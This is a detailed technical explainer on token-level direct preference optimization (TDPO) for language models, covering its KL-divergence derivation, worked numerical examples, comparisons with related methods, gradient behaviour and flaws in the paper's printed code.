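# Token-level KL terms in direct preference optimization: TDPO and its variants

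## How direct preference optimization uses a reference model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), fine-tunes a language model on human judgments of its answers. Its main attraction is that a developer needs only a set of compared answers and a frozen copy of the starting model, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a variant, TDPO, whose loss also compares the trained model's predictions with the frozen copy's at every position of an answer. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. DPO also relies on a KL divergence, but less directly, and the case for TDPO depends on this difference.

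### Preference pairs and next-token distributions

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list that usually has tens of thousands of entries. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the log probability of y is a sum with one term per token.

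Each preference pair in the training data has a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Training updates the policy π_θ and keeps the reference model π_ref fixed. The reference is usually a model that has already been trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the policy starts as an exact copy of it.

### From a penalized reward to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of training on preferences. In RLHF a developer first fits a reward function r(x, y), which scores a response to a prompt, and then trains the policy to maximize

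E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π_θ(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) ),

where the responses y come from the policy itself. The penalty is there because a policy that chases the score alone tends to exploit errors in the reward function and to lose fluency. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference.

For a given reward this problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

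The best policy, π_opt, is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted towards high-reward responses. Dividing π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) by the partition function Z(x), its sum over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective for each prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π_θ || π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π_θ equals π_opt.

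Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since the sum runs over every text that the model could write. DPO gets around this by solving the same formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

DPO then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Under this model, the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l is σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if y_w's reward is one unit higher, it is 73%. Both rewards contain the same term, β log Z(x), because Z depends only on the prompt, so the term cancels in the subtraction.

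What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply. Putting the trainable policy in place of π_opt and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

The log-ratio of a response is log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and β times the log-ratio acts as the response's reward. The expression inside the sigmoid is the margin. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training then increases the margin.

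The KL penalty no longer appears explicitly in the DPO loss. It remains only through π_ref in the log-ratios, which constrains the policy weakly. For example, with β = 0.1, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. Log-ratios of −10 and −15 give the same margin and loss, although the policy has moved much further from the reference on both responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) cites several teams that saw DPO lower the probability of chosen and rejected responses together.

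### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the literature on DPO uses both directions. The forward KL, KL(π_ref || π_θ), averages log(π_ref/π_θ) under the reference model. The reverse KL, KL(π_θ || π_ref), averages log(π_θ/π_ref) under the policy and appears in the RLHF objective. The names are not used consistently. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) use "reverse" for KL(π_ref || π_θ).

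Suppose a review begins "The film was" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The two sums, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Next token | π_ref | π_θ | Term in the forward KL | Term in the reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.235 | 0.376 |
| fine | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.208 | −0.104 |
| dull | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.277 | −0.069 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.203 |

The two KL values are close here, but they differ widely when the policy's probability for a token falls almost to zero. If "good" stays at 0.80 and almost all of the probability of "dull" moves to "fine", the policy becomes (0.80, 0.1995, 0.0005). The forward KL then jumps from 0.25 to 1.09, while the reverse KL rises only from 0.20 to 0.29. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, explains that when the policy's probability for an outcome goes to zero and the reference's does not, that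 outcome's term grows without limit in the forward KL but shrinks to zero in the reverse KL.

Researchers call forward KL "mass-covering" (or "mode-covering") because a model fitted with it has to keep some probability wherever the other distribution has some. They call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because the fitted model can settle on one peak, or mode, of the other distribution and neglect the rest. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) connect mode-seeking to the loss of variety that several teams had observed after RLHF, and Zeng and colleagues follow that argument in choosing forward KL for TDPO. These tendencies hold only under certain conditions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the intuition assumes a policy with a single mode. In a policy with several modes, forward KL can move probability away from an old mode to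 cover a new target, while reverse KL leaves the old mode alone.

Wang and colleagues brought forward KL into DPO directly, by replacing the divergence in the original objective. A naive replacement brings Z(x) back, because under other divergences it is no longer a separate term that subtraction can remove. They showed that for a family of divergences, including forward KL, the reward is still a function of π_θ/π_ref plus a constant that cancels. Under forward KL, that function is −β · π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x), which replaces the log-ratio. Their method, f-DPO, therefore changes the formula for the reward but still computes it from the probabilities of the two responses under the two models.

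### Sequential KL and the tokens that DPO ignores

At each position, the DPO loss uses only the probability that each model assigns to the token that occurs in the response, and ignores the rest of the predicted distribution. In the example above, if the response continues with "good", the log-ratio at that position is log(0.80/0.50) = 0.47. It is the same whether the policy gives "dull" a probability of 0.05 or 0.0005, although the forward KL at that position differs by a factor of more than four between the two cases.

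Zeng and colleagues use a quantity that does see the difference, the sequential KL divergence (SeqKL). For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, its forward version is

SeqKL(x, y; π_ref || π_θ) = Σ KL( π_ref(·|s_t) || π_θ(·|s_t) ), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where s_t stands for the prompt followed by the first t − 1 tokens of y. At every position the calculation compares the two full next-token distributions, over the whole vocabulary, and then adds up the results. The response serves only to supply the contexts. Both models produce the full distributions anyway whenever they process a response, so the extra arithmetic is small next to the cost of running them.

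### Whose responses supply the contexts

If responses are sampled from the first distribution in the divergence, the average of SeqKL equals the KL divergence between the two models over whole responses. The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is also a sum over tokens. Averaging each term over the next token, sampled from the first model given the context, gives the KL divergence at that position. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) states as a theorem that the KL divergence between two language models equals the sum of the next-token divergences over all contexts, each weighted by the probability that the first model reaches that context.

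For the same two models, the average SeqKL depends a good deal on how the responses are weighted. Suppose the reviews in the example have two tokens, and the two models have the same next-token distribution after "good" but differ by a forward KL of 1 after "fine" or "dull". The reference model generates "fine" or "dull" half of the time, so the forward KL over whole responses is 0.25 for the first token plus 0.5 × 1 for the second, or 0.75. The policy generates those words only a fifth of the time, so the average SeqKL over its responses is 0.45. If 90% of the chosen responses in a dataset begin with "good" and the rest with "dull", and these proportions are reversed for the rejected responses, the average SeqKL is 0.35 on the chosen responses and 1.15 on the rejected ones.

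TDPO computes SeqKL along the responses in the dataset. For forward SeqKL, the theorem requires responses from the reference model. Some preference datasets meet this requirement, but developers often reuse data that other models or people wrote. Even when both responses in every pair come from the reference model, averaging over only the chosen responses does not estimate the forward KL correctly, because annotators selected them; the average must include the rejected responses too. Sampling from the policy would not fix the forward version either. Tang and Munos show that minimizing next-token divergences of the form KL(π_ref || π_θ) along the policy's own samples does not follow the gradient, or even part of the gradient, of any known divergence between whole responses.

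The reverse version should be estimated from the policy's own samples, and SeqKL measures it well on them. Amini and colleagues used DPO to tune GPT-2, a small language model, towards positive film reviews, and drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. Reverse SeqKL and the ordinary estimate, which uses only the sampled tokens, both averaged 6.76. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.11 for SeqKL and 0.16 for the ordinary estimate.

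The choice of responses also determines what a penalty can prevent. Song and colleagues proved that DPO's implicit constraint holds only for responses covered by the data. Their counterexample has three possible responses, of which the reference model can produce only the first two. Suppose it gives each of these a probability of 0.5 and they are equally good. A policy with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 ranks the first two correctly and has log-ratios close to the right value of zero, so the DPO loss barely penalizes it. But its reverse KL is infinite because it gives a probability of 0.10 to a response that the reference model never produces. Real language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the divergence is large but finite.

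The gap also appears in training. Song and colleagues built HyPO, a hybrid method that adds an explicit reverse KL penalty to DPO, computed on samples from the policy. They tested it on a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters and three random seeds. The reverse KL to the reference was 69 under DPO and 49 under HyPO, while the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. At least in that setting, DPO had drifted further from the reference than it needed to for summaries of that quality. HyPO has to generate new text throughout training. TDPO avoids this, but its penalty acts directly only in contexts from the dataset, so it can affect what the policy writes by itself only through generalization.

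Zeng and colleagues found that under DPO, SeqKL, which measures the policy's divergence from the reference model, grew faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. They added the difference between the two to the loss to limit it. They report that this balances the divergence and produces better answers without the usual loss of diversity. These two claims need to be checked separately, because the added terms could balance the divergence without improving the trade-off between diversity and quality.

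## Deriving the token-level loss, and what the derivation assumes

Zeng and colleagues get TDPO's KL terms by repeating the DPO derivation for each token. They solve a penalized reward problem, rearrange the solution to express the reward, and substitute that expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The algebra is correct, but the KL terms appear only because the optimal policy in this derivation differs from DPO's.

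### An objective for each next token

The derivation treats generating a response as a series of decisions, where at step t the model chooses the next token y_t given the prefix s_t. Each token receives a reward R(s_t, y_t), and these rewards are assumed to add up to the reward of the whole response, r(x, y). This assumption doesn't restrict r(x, y), since one can always assign the entire reward to the last token.

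Three quantities from reinforcement learning describe the prospects from a prefix s when the reference model does the writing:

- Q_ref(s, z) is the future reward to expect if the next token is z and the reference model writes everything after it.
- V_ref(s) is the future reward to expect if the reference model also chooses the next token. It is the average of Q_ref(s, z) over tokens z from π_ref.
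- A_ref(s, z) = Q_ref(s, z) − V_ref(s) is the advantage of z, or how much better it is than the reference model's average choice.

At each prefix, the policy should maximize

E( A_ref(s, z) ) − β · KL( π_θ(·|s) || π_ref(·|s) ),

where the token z comes from the policy. The model for this objective is Trust Region Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method from 2015. Zeng and colleagues prove that if a policy's expected advantage is at least zero at every prefix, its average reward is at least as high as the reference model's. The best policy for the objective always meets this condition. The reference model itself scores exactly zero, so the maximum cannot be negative, and the expected advantage must be at least as large as the KL penalty.

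In that proof the prefixes come from the new policy, but the objective takes them from the dataset, and this substitution matters a great deal. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same substitution for a related method because the true distribution of prefixes depends on the policy, which makes the problem hard to solve.

With the prefixes fixed, each one poses the same problem as in DPO, with next tokens in place of whole responses. The solution therefore has the same form:

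π_tok(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) · exp( Q_ref(s, z)/β ) / Z(s).

Here π_tok is the ideal token-level policy, and the partition function Z(s) is the average of exp( Q_ref(s, z)/β ) over the reference model's next tokens. Solving for Q_ref gives

Q_ref(s, z) = β log( π_tok(z|s) / π_ref(z|s) ) + β log Z(s).

DPO's partition function cancels because it depends only on the prompt, but Z(s) depends on the whole prefix. Once the chosen and rejected responses differ in a token, all their later prefixes differ too, so simple subtraction no longer cancels the partition functions.

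### How a reverse KL penalty produces a forward KL term

Zeng and colleagues get around this by rewriting the Bradley–Terry model in terms of advantages. After the model writes y_t, it is at the next prefix, so Q_ref(s_t, y_t) = R(s_t, y_t) + V_ref(s_{t+1}). The advantage of y_t is therefore R(s_t, y_t) + V_ref(s_{t+1}) − V_ref(s_t). In the sum over a response, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes, meaning that these values cancel, and the value after the final token is zero. What remains is

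Σ A_ref(s_t, y_t) = r(x, y) − V_ref(x).

Both responses share V_ref(x), so the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l is the sigmoid of the difference between their summed advantages.

Zeng and colleagues identify this rewritten form with the regret preference model of Knox and colleagues (2022), in which people judge a course of action by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. Regret and summed reward can predict different preferences when people compare fragments of behaviour that start or end in different situations. They agree here because two complete responses to one prompt start from the same place and no reward follows the end of either. The rewriting therefore adds no assumption about how people judge.

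The last step is to expand V_ref. It is the average of Q_ref under the reference model, so averaging the formula for Q_ref gives

V_ref(s) = −β · KL( π_ref(·|s) || π_tok(·|s) ) + β log Z(s).

Subtracting this from Q_ref removes Z(s):

A_ref(s, z) = β log( π_tok(z|s) / π_ref(z|s) ) + β · KL( π_ref(·|s) || π_tok(·|s) ).

The reverse KL penalty in the objective puts the log of π_tok/π_ref into the solution, but the direction of the new KL term depends on which model's distribution this log ratio is averaged over. V_ref describes what happens when the reference model generates text, so the average is taken under π_ref, which gives minus the forward KL.

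Adding up the advantages over a response gives β times its log-ratio plus β times its forward SeqKL. As in DPO, the trainable policy then takes the place of the ideal one. The result is the TDPO1 loss:

L_TDPO1 = −E log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − β · ( SeqKL(x, y_l; π_ref || π_θ) − SeqKL(x, y_w; π_ref || π_θ) ) ).

In the earlier example with β = 0.1, DPO has a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. If the SeqKL is 4 on the chosen response and 7 on the rejected one, the TDPO1 margin is 0.2 and the loss is 0.60. If the SeqKL is 40 on both, the margin is 0.5 again. The loss depends on the SeqKL terms only through their difference, so raising both by the same amount does not change it.

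In the derivation, the new forward KL terms act as a baseline correction, although Zeng and colleagues present them as constraints that work alongside the reverse KL already in DPO. Under the reference model, the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) at a prefix is minus the forward KL. Adding the forward KL brings that average to zero, as an advantage requires. The correction for the chosen response has a plus sign in the margin, so more divergence on that response lowers the loss.

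This weakens the argument that TDPO's forward KL terms protect variety. That argument comes from f-DPO, which penalizes any divergence of the policy from the reference, and it does not necessarily hold for a difference between two forward KLs. The derivation also does not cover TDPO2, which modifies the derived loss by rescaling the difference and blocking part of its gradient.

### A token-level derivation with no KL term

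Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, also derived DPO token by token, and they obtained the original DPO loss with nothing added. They assume that the optimal policy, instead of the reference model, writes the rest of the response. Let V_soft(s) be the highest KL-penalized reward that any policy can expect from the prefix s. The optimal policy then satisfies

β log( π_opt(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ) = R(s_t, y_t) + V_soft(s_{t+1}) − V_soft(s_t).

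These values also telescope, so over a whole response, β times the log-ratio equals r(x, y) − V_soft(x). The V_soft(x) term, which is β log Z(x) in the original derivation, cancels because both responses start from the same prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that DPO's token-level log-ratios can represent any assignment of rewards to tokens, up to changes that don't affect the optimal policy. In this sense, DPO is a token-level method even without added KL terms.

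TDPO needs them because its derivation mixes two kinds of value. The telescoping sum uses V_ref(s), a plain average over the reference model's next tokens. The formula for π_tok uses β log Z(s), an average that gives extra weight to good tokens. The difference between them remains at every prefix:

β log Z(s) − V_ref(s) = β · KL( π_ref(·|s) || π_tok(·|s) ).

The forward KL times β is the gain in penalized reward from improving the next token at s while the reference model writes the rest. In the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues, V_soft serves as both value functions, so the difference between them is zero.

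The mismatch comes from the choice of prefixes. If the prefixes in TDPO's objective were sampled from the policy being optimized, the advantages would sum over a response to r(x, y) − V_ref(x), and the next-token penalties would sum, on average, to the reverse KL over whole responses. The objective would then equal the RLHF objective minus a constant, and its solution would be the policy from which DPO is derived. With fixed prefixes, a token gets no credit for leading to a prefix from which the policy can do much better than the reference model. TDPO's optimal policy is therefore a one-step improvement on the reference model, made separately at each prefix.

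### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens, each either a or b. The reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5 at each step, and β is 1. The response aa has a reward of 2, ab has 0, and ba and bb each have 1.

If the reference model writes the second token, the average reward is 1 whether the first token is *a* or *b*. TDPO's ideal policy π_tok therefore chooses *a* as the first token half of the time. After *a*, it chooses *a* again with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881, and after *b*, it chooses each token with probability 0.5.

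The sequence-level optimum π_opt has the same second-token probabilities but starts with token a 60.7% of the time, because a policy can gain more by choosing its second token well after a than after b. V_soft is 1.434 after a and 1 after b, which gives σ(1.434 − 1) = 0.607.

| Response | Reward | Probability under π_opt | Probability under π_tok | Log-ratio of π_tok | SeqKL of π_tok | Log-ratio plus SeqKL |
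|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.534 | 0.440 | 0.566 | 0.434 | 1 |
| ab | 0 | 0.072 | 0.060 | −1.434 | 0.434 | −1 |
| ba | 1 | 0.197 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bb | 1 | 0.197 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column equals the reward minus V_ref(x), which is 1 here, as the derivation requires.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer aa to ba with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73.1%. The log-ratios of π_opt for these responses are 0.760 and −0.240, which differ by exactly 1, so the DPO formula reproduces this probability. The log-ratios of π_tok differ by only 0.566, which would imply 63.8%. The KL terms account for the remaining 0.434. For aa and ab, which have the same first token, the KL terms cancel. In general, KL terms can affect the comparison only at positions after the first token at which two responses differ.

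Both losses can therefore fit the same preferences perfectly, but with different policies. Under the KL-penalized objective that DPO starts from, π_opt scores 1.240, π_tok scores 1.217, and the reference model scores 1, so the one-step policy π_tok achieves about 90% of the possible gain over the reference model.

The shortfall grows when β is small. With β = 0.1, which Zeng and colleagues took from DPO's official code for their film-review experiment, the sequence-level optimum starts with *a* more than 99.9% of the time, while the one-step policy does so only half of the time. Their scores are 1.861 and 1.465, and the one-step policy gets 54% of the possible gain. The size of the effect in real text depends on how much later choices can change the reward. If they can hardly change it, V_ref and V_soft are almost equal and the two solutions are nearly the same.

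At any given reverse KL over whole responses, no policy has a higher expected reward than the sequence-level optimum for a suitable β. In the example, π_tok with β = 1 has an expected reward of 1.381 and a reverse KL of 0.164, while a sequence-level optimum with β of about 1.18 has the same reverse KL and an expected reward of 1.399. If TDPO reaches a better reward–KL frontier than DPO in an experiment, the advantage must therefore come from training, not from TDPO's ideal solution. Limited data and a limited number of training steps keep both methods from reaching their ideal solutions.

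### How later papers place TDPO

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of DPO that reduces the penalty on some tokens of the rejected response. The paper groups this method with TDPO as departing from the "sequence-level dual", the exact correspondence between the DPO loss and the KL-penalized problem over whole responses, to assign credit more finely. The example confirms that TDPO1 departs from this correspondence. TDPO1 still corresponds exactly to the one-step improvement problem, whereas the paper describes GAW-PO's weighted loss as a surrogate with no exact derivation.

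The point about credit applies less well to TDPO. In its review of earlier methods, the same paper notes that TDPO weights all tokens equally. The KL at a given position depends on the prefix, not on which token comes next, so it can distinguish one prefix from another but cannot mark one of two competing tokens as better.

Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, try to fit TDPO back into the sequence-level framework. They replace the reference model in the RLHF objective with a general prior ζ(y) and derive a loss in which log(π_θ/ζ) takes the place of the log-ratio. To recover a known method, they look for the prior that reproduces its loss. For TDPO1 that prior is

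ζ(y) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( −SeqKL(x, y; π_ref || π_θ) ).

The two loss formulas match, but the derivation holds the prior ζ fixed while solving for the best policy, even though ζ contains that policy. The match therefore does not show that TDPO1 solves a KL-penalized problem over whole responses with any fixed reference.

Computing ζ from π_tok and then holding it fixed helps explain the one-step solution, because π_tok is the best policy for the resulting prior. In the two-token example, this prior starts with the token a only 39.3% of the time, and the rewards raise that to 50%. The factor exp(−SeqKL) lowers the weight of responses that pass through prefixes where the policy has changed a lot. The policy had the most to gain at those prefixes, so the lower weight cancels the benefit of steering towards them.

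*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) accepts the one-step target but disputes how TDPO learns it. It argues that TDPO leaves the optimality of each token choice implicit because it still applies the Bradley–Terry model to whole responses. Its own method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), applies the model at every position. The probability that the t-th token of the chosen response is preferred to the t-th token of the rejected one depends on the difference between their scores, which are given by either Q_ref or A_ref.

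The two tokens usually follow different prefixes, so a correction remains here too. If the score is Q_ref, the correction is the ratio of the two partition functions. If it is A_ref, the correction is the exponential of the difference between the forward KLs at the two prefixes, which is TDPO's term for a single position. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the correction as comparing how far the best policy must move from the reference at each prefix. They prove that a sufficiently flexible model recovers the solution of TDPO's objective if it minimizes their loss.

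With ideal data, TDPO1 also recovers that solution. For any policy, a token's log-ratio plus the forward KL averages to zero under the reference model at each prefix. If the totals of this quantity over complete responses match the rewards of all those responses, up to a constant for the prompt, then averaging the totals over the reference model's continuations gives A_ref for every token, which determines the policy at every prefix. The argument needs comparisons that cover every possible response, which no dataset provides. Nguyen and colleagues' objection therefore concerns how well the signal reaches individual tokens when data are limited.

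TBPO gets its more direct signal from a stronger assumption. Annotators compare complete answers; they don't judge the third word of one against the third word of the other. Nguyen and colleagues also define the probability that one partial response beats another as a product over positions. If two responses are evenly matched at each of two positions, each wins with probability 0.25, so the two probabilities sum to 0.5 instead of 1. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model would give each response a probability of 0.5.

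### Dropping the partition functions instead

The derivation of TGDPO, the method of Zhu and colleagues, produces the same partition functions and discards them. It starts from a next-token problem in which β is multiplied at each token by a positive factor f, based on a score from an earlier DPO run, so that some tokens count for more than others. As before, solving for the reward leaves a term with log Z(s) at every position.

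Let φ be the difference between the weighted log-ratios of the two responses, and let D be the difference between their partition terms. The probability of the recorded preference is then σ(φ + D). Nobody can compute D, because it depends on the unknown true rewards. Zhu and colleagues argue that this does not matter, because D does not depend on the policy being trained and the sigmoid always increases, so σ(φ + D) and σ(φ) have the same maxima and rise in the same directions.

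That argument holds for one pair but fails for a loss over a dataset, which adds up −log σ over many pairs, each with its own D. Take aa and ba from the example again, with f = 1 and the whole reward on the last token. Log Z is 0 at the prompt, 1.434 after a and 1 after b, so D is 0.434. Suppose 73.1% of annotators prefer aa and the rest prefer ba. The loss with D is lowest at φ = 0.566, and the loss without D is lowest at φ = 1. When φ is between these two values, minimizing the loss with D lowers φ, and minimizing the loss without D raises it.

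The theorem does not show this because a single pair has no finite optimum. With or without D, the probability keeps rising as the margin grows. The same holds for a dataset in which every pair has one label and the model can fit every label. If annotators disagree, or similar pairs have conflicting labels, there is a finite optimum, and D affects where it lies. Even without disagreement, D changes the weight of each pair during training. At the start, when φ is 0, the pair with aa as the chosen response has a gradient weight of 0.393 with D in the loss and 0.5 without it.

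Zhu and colleagues note that their loss becomes the DPO loss when f = 1. Dropping D is safe in that case because the DPO loss is exact for the problem over whole responses, as Rafailov and colleagues' derivation shows, but Zhu and colleagues' theorem does not give this reason. The same telescoping still works if β varies with the prefix alone, because the value at each prefix absorbs that prefix's partition function. In TGDPO, however, f also depends on the next token and on whether the response was chosen or rejected, so the terms no longer cancel. Dutulescu and colleagues see a similar obstacle in their own method. Their token weights can be read as a β that varies by token, but they say this reading is not exact, because the coefficient is not a consistent function of the prefix across the two responses.

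Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) also let β vary by token in *Se-DPO*. They state that the partition functions generally do not cancel between the chosen and rejected responses, and they call their loss an approximation. They rescale the token weights to average one within each response, which prevents training from inflating the term left over from the partition functions by raising all the weights together. That term remains, and its size depends on the prefixes in each pair.

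## What the KL terms do to the gradient

Training usually stops well short of the ideal policy, so the practical effect of TDPO's KL terms depends on how they change each update. If M is the margin of a preference pair, with any KL terms included, a gradient step on the loss moves the parameters in the direction

σ(−M) · ∇M.

The KL terms change both factors of the loss gradient, σ(−M) and ∇M. The weight σ(−M) scales the pair's contribution to the gradient. It is 0.5 when the margin M is zero and falls towards zero as M grows. The vector ∇M points in the direction in which M increases fastest.

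### More weight on pairs with unequal divergence

Zeng and colleagues write TDPO1's margin as u − δ, where u is DPO's margin and δ is β times the difference in SeqKL between the responses (rejected minus chosen). If the policy has moved further from the reference on the rejected response, δ is positive, which lowers the margin and raises the pair's weight in the gradient. They expect δ to usually be positive, because SeqKL grew faster on rejected responses when they trained with DPO.

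In an example pair with β = 0.1, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and a SeqKL of 5, and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −8 and a SeqKL of 12. TDPO2, the second version of the method, counts half of the SeqKL difference by default.

| | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2 (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Weight σ(−M) | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

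TDPO1 gives this pair 58% more weight than DPO does, and TDPO2 gives it 28% more.

A log-ratio of −8 means the rejected response is about 3,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference, which is progress under DPO's objective. But a SeqKL of 12 means the average log-ratios under the reference model add up to −12 along that response, so its tokens together lost less log-probability than the typical alternatives did. TDPO1 scores the response at −8 + 12 = 4, above the reference model's baseline of zero, and keeps pushing that score down.

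### Why the chosen response needs different treatment

The KL part of TDPO1's gradient raises SeqKL on the chosen response and lowers it on the rejected one. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the KL's role as a baseline. Training can raise a chosen token's score by making the token more likely or by lowering the average log-ratio under the reference model. Lowering that average increases the forward KL. On the rejected response, training instead raises the average, which reduces the KL.

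In the film-review example, TDPO1 rewards a loss of variety. Suppose the chosen response continues with "good". Moving almost all of the probability of "dull" to "fine" doesn't change the DPO margin at that position, but it adds 0.84β to the TDPO1 margin because the forward KL rises from 0.25 to 1.09. The log-ratio of "good" can never exceed log(1/0.5) = 0.69, whereas the forward KL has no upper limit, so suppressing alternatives can raise the margin without limit.

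On chosen responses, TDPO1 encourages the loss of variety that forward KL is supposed to prevent. It can also close the gap between the two SeqKLs by increasing the smaller one, so a small gap alone does not show that the policy has stayed near the reference.

Zeng and colleagues did not want the extra push on chosen responses either, though for another reason. They expected it to speed up training and preferred stability. Their second loss keeps the chosen response's SeqKL as a number but blocks its gradient:

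The TDPO2 loss is L_TDPO2 = −E log σ( u − αβ · ( SeqKL(x, y_l; π_ref || π_θ) − sg( SeqKL(x, y_w; π_ref || π_θ) ) ) ), where u is the DPO reward margin between the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l, and sg stops the gradient. Each gradient step pushes the policy to increase u and to reduce the sequential KL on y_l, with the KL gradient weighted by αβ. No gradient flows through the KL on y_w, but its value still affects the size of the update. When it is larger, the argument of σ is larger, which reduces the weight on that pair's gradient.

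The stop-gradient operator sg returns its input unchanged but makes the optimizer treat the result as a constant. The coefficient α sets the size of the correction, and its default is 0.5. The update direction becomes

σ(−M) · ( ∇u − αβ · ∇SeqKL(x, y_l; π_ref || π_θ) ).

TDPO2's gradient combines DPO's direction with the gradient of a forward KL penalty in the contexts of the rejected response. The chosen response's SeqKL affects only the pair's weight. The argument that forward KL protects variety therefore holds in part for TDPO2, although it fails for TDPO1's difference of two KLs. The protection is limited because the penalty applies only along rejected responses and shrinks with the pair's weight as the margin grows.

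Blocking the gradient on one side means that the updates are in general not the gradient of any function, so even a very small step can increase the loss.

### The algorithm and the printed code

One pass through the data looks like this in pseudocode, with the sums over positions written out:

```
for each batch of triples (x, y_w, y_l):
    for each response y in (y_w, y_l):
        run π_θ and π_ref on x followed by y
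        for each position t of y (no prompt, no padding):
            ratio_t = log π_θ(y_t|s_t) − log π_ref(y_t|s_t)
            kl_t    = Σ_v π_ref(v|s_t) · (log π_ref(v|s_t) − log π_θ(v|s_t))
        R(y) = Σ_t ratio_t
        K(y) = Σ_t kl_t

    DPO:    m = R(y_w) − R(y_l)
    TDPO1:  m = R(y_w) − R(y_l) − (K(y_l) − K(y_w))
    TDPO2:  m = R(y_w) − R(y_l) − α · (K(y_l) − sg(K(y_w)))

    loss = average of −log σ(β · m) over the batch
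    update θ with the gradient of the loss; leave π_ref unchanged
```

The PyTorch function in the appendix of Zeng and colleagues' paper differs from this in two ways. It returns a separate loss for each position instead of summing over positions: it subtracts the terms for the t-th token of the rejected response from those for the t-th token of the chosen one, then applies the log-sigmoid to the difference. It also has no mask to exclude the prompt or the padding, the filler tokens that give all sequences in a batch the same length.

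The missing sum changes the method because the sigmoid is applied to each position instead of to the whole margin. Suppose the TDPO2 margin of 0.65 in the worked pair comes from ten positions that contribute 0.065 each. The formula gives the pair a weight of 0.34, but the printed function gives each position a weight of 0.48, almost as much as at the start of training. The weight therefore barely falls as the responses separate. A programmer who calls the function could discard the padding afterwards, but could not undo a sigmoid applied before the sum. The printed function also compares tokens by position, a strong assumption that Nguyen and colleagues make deliberately in TBPO but that TDPO's derivation does not support.

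A smaller numerical problem is that the function computes the reference probabilities before taking their logarithm, which produces an undefined value if a probability has rounded to zero. Computing the log-probabilities directly avoids this. The paper's equations and algorithm both use the summed SeqKL, so they are the safer guide for implementing TDPO.

### The update on the logits

The effect on individual tokens is easiest to see in the logits. A logit z_v is the raw score that the model gives to token v at a position, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

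π_θ(v|s) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_k), summed over all tokens k.

The log-probability of a token y is therefore z_y − log Σ exp(z_k). The forward KL contains the same logarithm with the opposite sign:

KL( π_ref || π_θ ) = log Σ exp(z_k) − Σ π_ref(k|s) · z_k + constant.

Adding the two removes the logarithm:

log π_θ(y|s) + KL( π_ref || π_θ ) = z_y − Σ π_ref(k|s) · z_k + constant.

Up to a constant that depends only on the reference model, TDPO1 scores a token by its logit minus the reference-weighted average of all the logits. Its margin is therefore linear in the logits at every position, whereas DPO's is nonlinear because it still contains the logarithm of the softmax normalizer.

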